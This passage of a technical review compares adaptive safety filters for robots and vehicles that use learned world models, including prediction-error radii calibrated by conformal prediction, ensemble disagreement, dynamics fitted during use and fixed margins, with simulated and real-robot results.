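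The car entered this area at step 10 and hit an obstacle when it used either of two existing adaptive filters. ACoFi's threshold didn't rise because its error stayed at zero for several steps. Its prediction and its updated estimate both came from a critic trained in the same incorrect model, and the updated estimate even indicated that the car was getting safer.

The second filter, UNISafe by Seo and colleagues, counts a prediction as a failure when the networks in an ensemble disagree about it. All the networks had learned the normal speed, so they made similar wrong predictions, and their disagreement stayed below the cutoff until the collision. Cao and Bansal mapped the disagreement across positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the slippery area and the rest of the road.

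This agrees with evidence from other groups. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement can fall during an imagined run while the errors grow. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a world model for a driving simulator that lost track of obstacles as it predicted further ahead. Ensemble disagreement distinguished cases with an obstacle from cases without one at an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.50 is chance.

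### Measuring the gap between prediction and observation

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the world model's error directly. At each step, the model predicts the next latent state ẑ, and the encoder then infers the actual latent state z from the new camera images. The error is the distance between the two:

$$e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$$

On the slippery road, the car travels farther per step than the model predicts, so the prediction error rises immediately. ACI turns the recorded errors into a radius. The filter finds the lowest safety value among all latent states within that radius of the predicted next state, and uses that value to judge the proposed action.

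Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.50, the value can fall by 0.20 per unit of distance, and the threshold is 0.15. With a radius of 1, the worst-case value is 0.30, so the action passes. With a radius of 2, it is 0.10, which is below the threshold, so the fallback policy takes over. In the slippery-road test, the filter intervened early enough to steer the car away from the obstacle.

A very large radius would include latent states that don't correspond to any physical state, so the radius has an upper limit, q_max. To set it, Cao and Bansal take a high percentile of the errors within each calibration run, then a high percentile of those values across all runs. At the start of a run, the filter has no recorded errors, so it uses q_max and is at its most cautious.

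The limit on the radius weakens the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps whose error exceeds the radius is at most

$$\alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

where α_traj and α_cal are the error levels for the two percentiles. In the tests on a real robot, α was 0.2 and the other two were 0.25. The guarantee therefore allows errors beyond the radius in 45% of steps over a long run, and in a quarter of runs it allows any number. The case for this filter rests on the experiments, not on the theorem.

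### Simulated and real robot arms

In the simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which were failures. Cao and Bansal compared their filter with LatentSafe (which doesn't adapt during use), UNISafe and ACoFi, and with using no filter.

Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. In one example, the world model's ordinary errors made LatentSafe intervene only after the vase had tipped too far to recover. Cao and Bansal then created larger errors by halving or doubling the time each model step represented, or by delaying the images by up to four steps. Under these conditions, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi.

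UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it was too cautious and often stalled. Its ensemble frequently classified the arm's state as unfamiliar, so the fallback policy kept taking over and couldn't bring the arm back to familiar states. Cao and Bansal suspect that the many kinds of contact in this task made the networks disagree more than they had on the road, where the method reacted too slowly.

The new filter also left more runs unfinished when the model's errors grew. It returned the arm to a recoverable position, but the task policy hadn't learned to continue from there. Training the task policy on interrupted runs might help.

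The real robot's task was to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded actions under each of the four filters, using 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. A good filter should make the failed recordings succeed without causing the successful ones to fail.

- **Normal conditions:** all four filters rescued many of the failed runs.
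- **A sudden, forceful throw:** the new filter and UNISafe still rescued many runs, while LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures.
- **Images delayed by ten steps**, or about two thirds of a second: the new filter rescued twice as many runs as the next best.

With the delayed images, the predictions of UNISafe's ensemble mostly agreed, probably because old images still resemble the training images. Replays also hide UNISafe's tendency to stall, since the recorded actions continue whatever the robot's state. Twenty runs per condition give only a rough estimate of a filter's rescue rate. If a filter rescued 15 of them, its true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

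Cao and Bansal acknowledge three limits. Their filter reacts to errors that have already occurred and gives no formal guarantee of safety. Searching for the worst case increases computing time from 17 or 18 milliseconds per step to about 40, which was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second but would be too slow for one that acts 50 times a second. The statistical guarantee assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which can fail if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions.

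The error measure can also rise by chance rather than because the model is wrong, which can cause false alarms. In one replay, it spiked when the tomato bounced around in the dustpan, although nothing about the robot had changed.

### Inferring what has changed

A wider margin makes the robot more careful but doesn't improve its predictions. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, try to work out the new dynamics during use. Their system, Adaptive Shielding, predicts the next state as a weighted sum of a few networks trained in advance:

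$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

The networks gᵢ stay fixed, while the weights bᵢ come from a least-squares fit to recent steps, which is quick because k is small. Suppose one network describes a car on a dry road and another describes the same car on ice. If recent movements lie halfway between their predictions, each network gets a weight of 0.5. The task policy and the cost critic receive the weights as extra inputs, so the critic can give the same action different scores on dry and icy roads.

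At run time, the shield samples several actions from the task policy and predicts where each would lead. An action passes if its predicted distance from the nearest obstacle exceeds the required distance by more than 2Γ, where Γ is a margin for prediction errors set by adaptive conformal prediction. The margin is doubled because the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle can be wrong. If no action passes, the shield takes the one with the largest predicted distance.

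The proof limits the average rate of violations to δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where δ is the error level of the margin and ε̄ is the share of steps in which no action passes. With δ = 0.02 and ε̄ = 0.10, the limit is 11.8%, so the guarantee is weak if the robot often gets into places with no safe way out. The guarantee also assumes that the margin covers the prediction errors as intended.

In simulation, Kwon and colleagues varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction between episodes. They trained the system with values from 0.3 to 1.7 times normal and tested it with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5 times normal. It generally had one of the best combinations of reward and safety, even though the standard methods used for comparison received the true values of these parameters as inputs. Episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute than with the base method.

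The shield didn't always reduce violations, though. During training on a button-pressing task, the base method violated its constraint in 1.69% of steps. The full system did so in 2.43%, 1.98%, 2.19% and 1.58% of steps when it sampled 5, 10, 20 and 50 actions, respectively. Kwon and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to large prediction errors, which make the safety ranking of the sampled actions unreliable.

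Adaptive Shielding collects errors for the first 100 steps of each episode without applying its conformal margin. This is a serious weakness, because the robot has the least information about its new dynamics during those steps. The method also needs earlier data that resemble the new conditions, and nobody has yet tested it on a real robot. Kwon and colleagues warn that its statistical guarantee could give users false confidence in extreme conditions.

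*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) adapts faster by choosing among ready-made models. Its filter uses a hand-designed safety function instead of a learned critic. The filter ranks thousands of candidate models by their prediction errors over the last few steps, then requires an action to be safe under the best model, or under every model within a chosen tolerance of the best. It ignores data from before this short window. A one-step window reacts fastest but is sensitive to noise, while a long one keeps outdated data.

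They simulated a drone with an unknown payload in wind that reversed without warning. With the adaptive filter and a window of 0.1 seconds, the drone reached its goal safely from all 26 starting points. With five other filters that had no access to the true conditions, the success rate ranged from 0% to 88%. Three of those five were also adaptive, but they were at a disadvantage because they treated the disturbance as an added force and didn't model the payload's effect on control. A real drone then flew past an obstacle while a fan pushed it towards the obstacle. It kept its distance in all eight flights with the adaptive filter, but came too close in six of eight with a fixed model. The guarantee requires at least one retained model that is no more optimistic than reality, and a command that satisfies all the retained models.

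### Fixed margins as a competitor

A margin chosen well beforehand can work at least as well as one updated during use. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested filters for cruise control in simulation, changing the car's mass, the slope of the road and the strength of the engine and brakes. An episode counted as safe if the car always kept the required distance from the vehicle ahead.

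In one comparison, a fixed margin chosen on separate development data was safe in 162 of 180 episodes, ACI in 157, and the paper's adaptive filter in 158. The 95% interval for the difference between the adaptive filter and the fixed margin includes zero, so the test doesn't show which is better.

Zhou and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 2,400 episodes per method. Their adaptive filter was safe in 94.3% of episodes, compared with 88.9% for a fixed margin taken from ordinary calibration data. But a larger fixed margin reached 95.3%, and a fixed rule that let the spare distance shrink by at most a fifth per step, under any of eight vehicle models, reached 99.0%. They conclude that the evidence shows no universal advantage for online adaptation.

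Fixed margins suit cruise control because engineers can list the likely changes in advance. In the tomato experiment, LatentSafe's fixed threshold prevented few failures after the forceful throw. Adapting the threshold is most useful when errors are usually small but occasionally grow much larger, because a fixed margin wide enough for the worst case would stop the robot from working.

### What each warning signal can detect

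| Signal | What it can detect | What it can miss | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement (UNISafe) | Unfamiliar states and actions | Changed dynamics in familiar-looking states | Before the action |
| Critic's prediction against its updated estimate (ACoFi) | Unexpected falls in the critic's own safety value | Errors that the critic makes consistently | One step after |
| Predicted against observed state (Cao and Bansal) | Changed motion and delayed images | Hazards that the encoder leaves out | One step after |
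| Dynamics fitted to recent steps (Adaptive Shielding) | How the robot's response has changed | Changes unlike any in its training data | After enough steps for a fit |

Ensemble disagreement is the only one of these signals that can stop a robot before its first unfamiliar action. The difference between predicted and observed states is the best supported signal for changed dynamics, because the observation comes from outside the model. The two signals cover different failures, so an engineer could reject an action when either is high, though this would also cause more false alarms. None of these experiments tested that combination.

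All four signals depend on the information that the sensors and encoder pass on. If the encoder discards information about a thin cable, the predicted and observed latent states can match perfectly while the gripper moves towards the cable. Detecting such hazards requires a better encoder or better sensors rather than a faster way to adjust the threshold.

The three signals that rely on observed results also can't react until at least one bad step has occurred. The margin must therefore be wide enough to absorb that step at the start of a run and after any long period without errors. Starting with the largest radius, as Cao and Bansal do, is the safer default. A minimum would keep later successes from narrowing the margin too far, but when Zhou and colleagues added one to ACI, it covered more prediction errors without making any more episodes safe.
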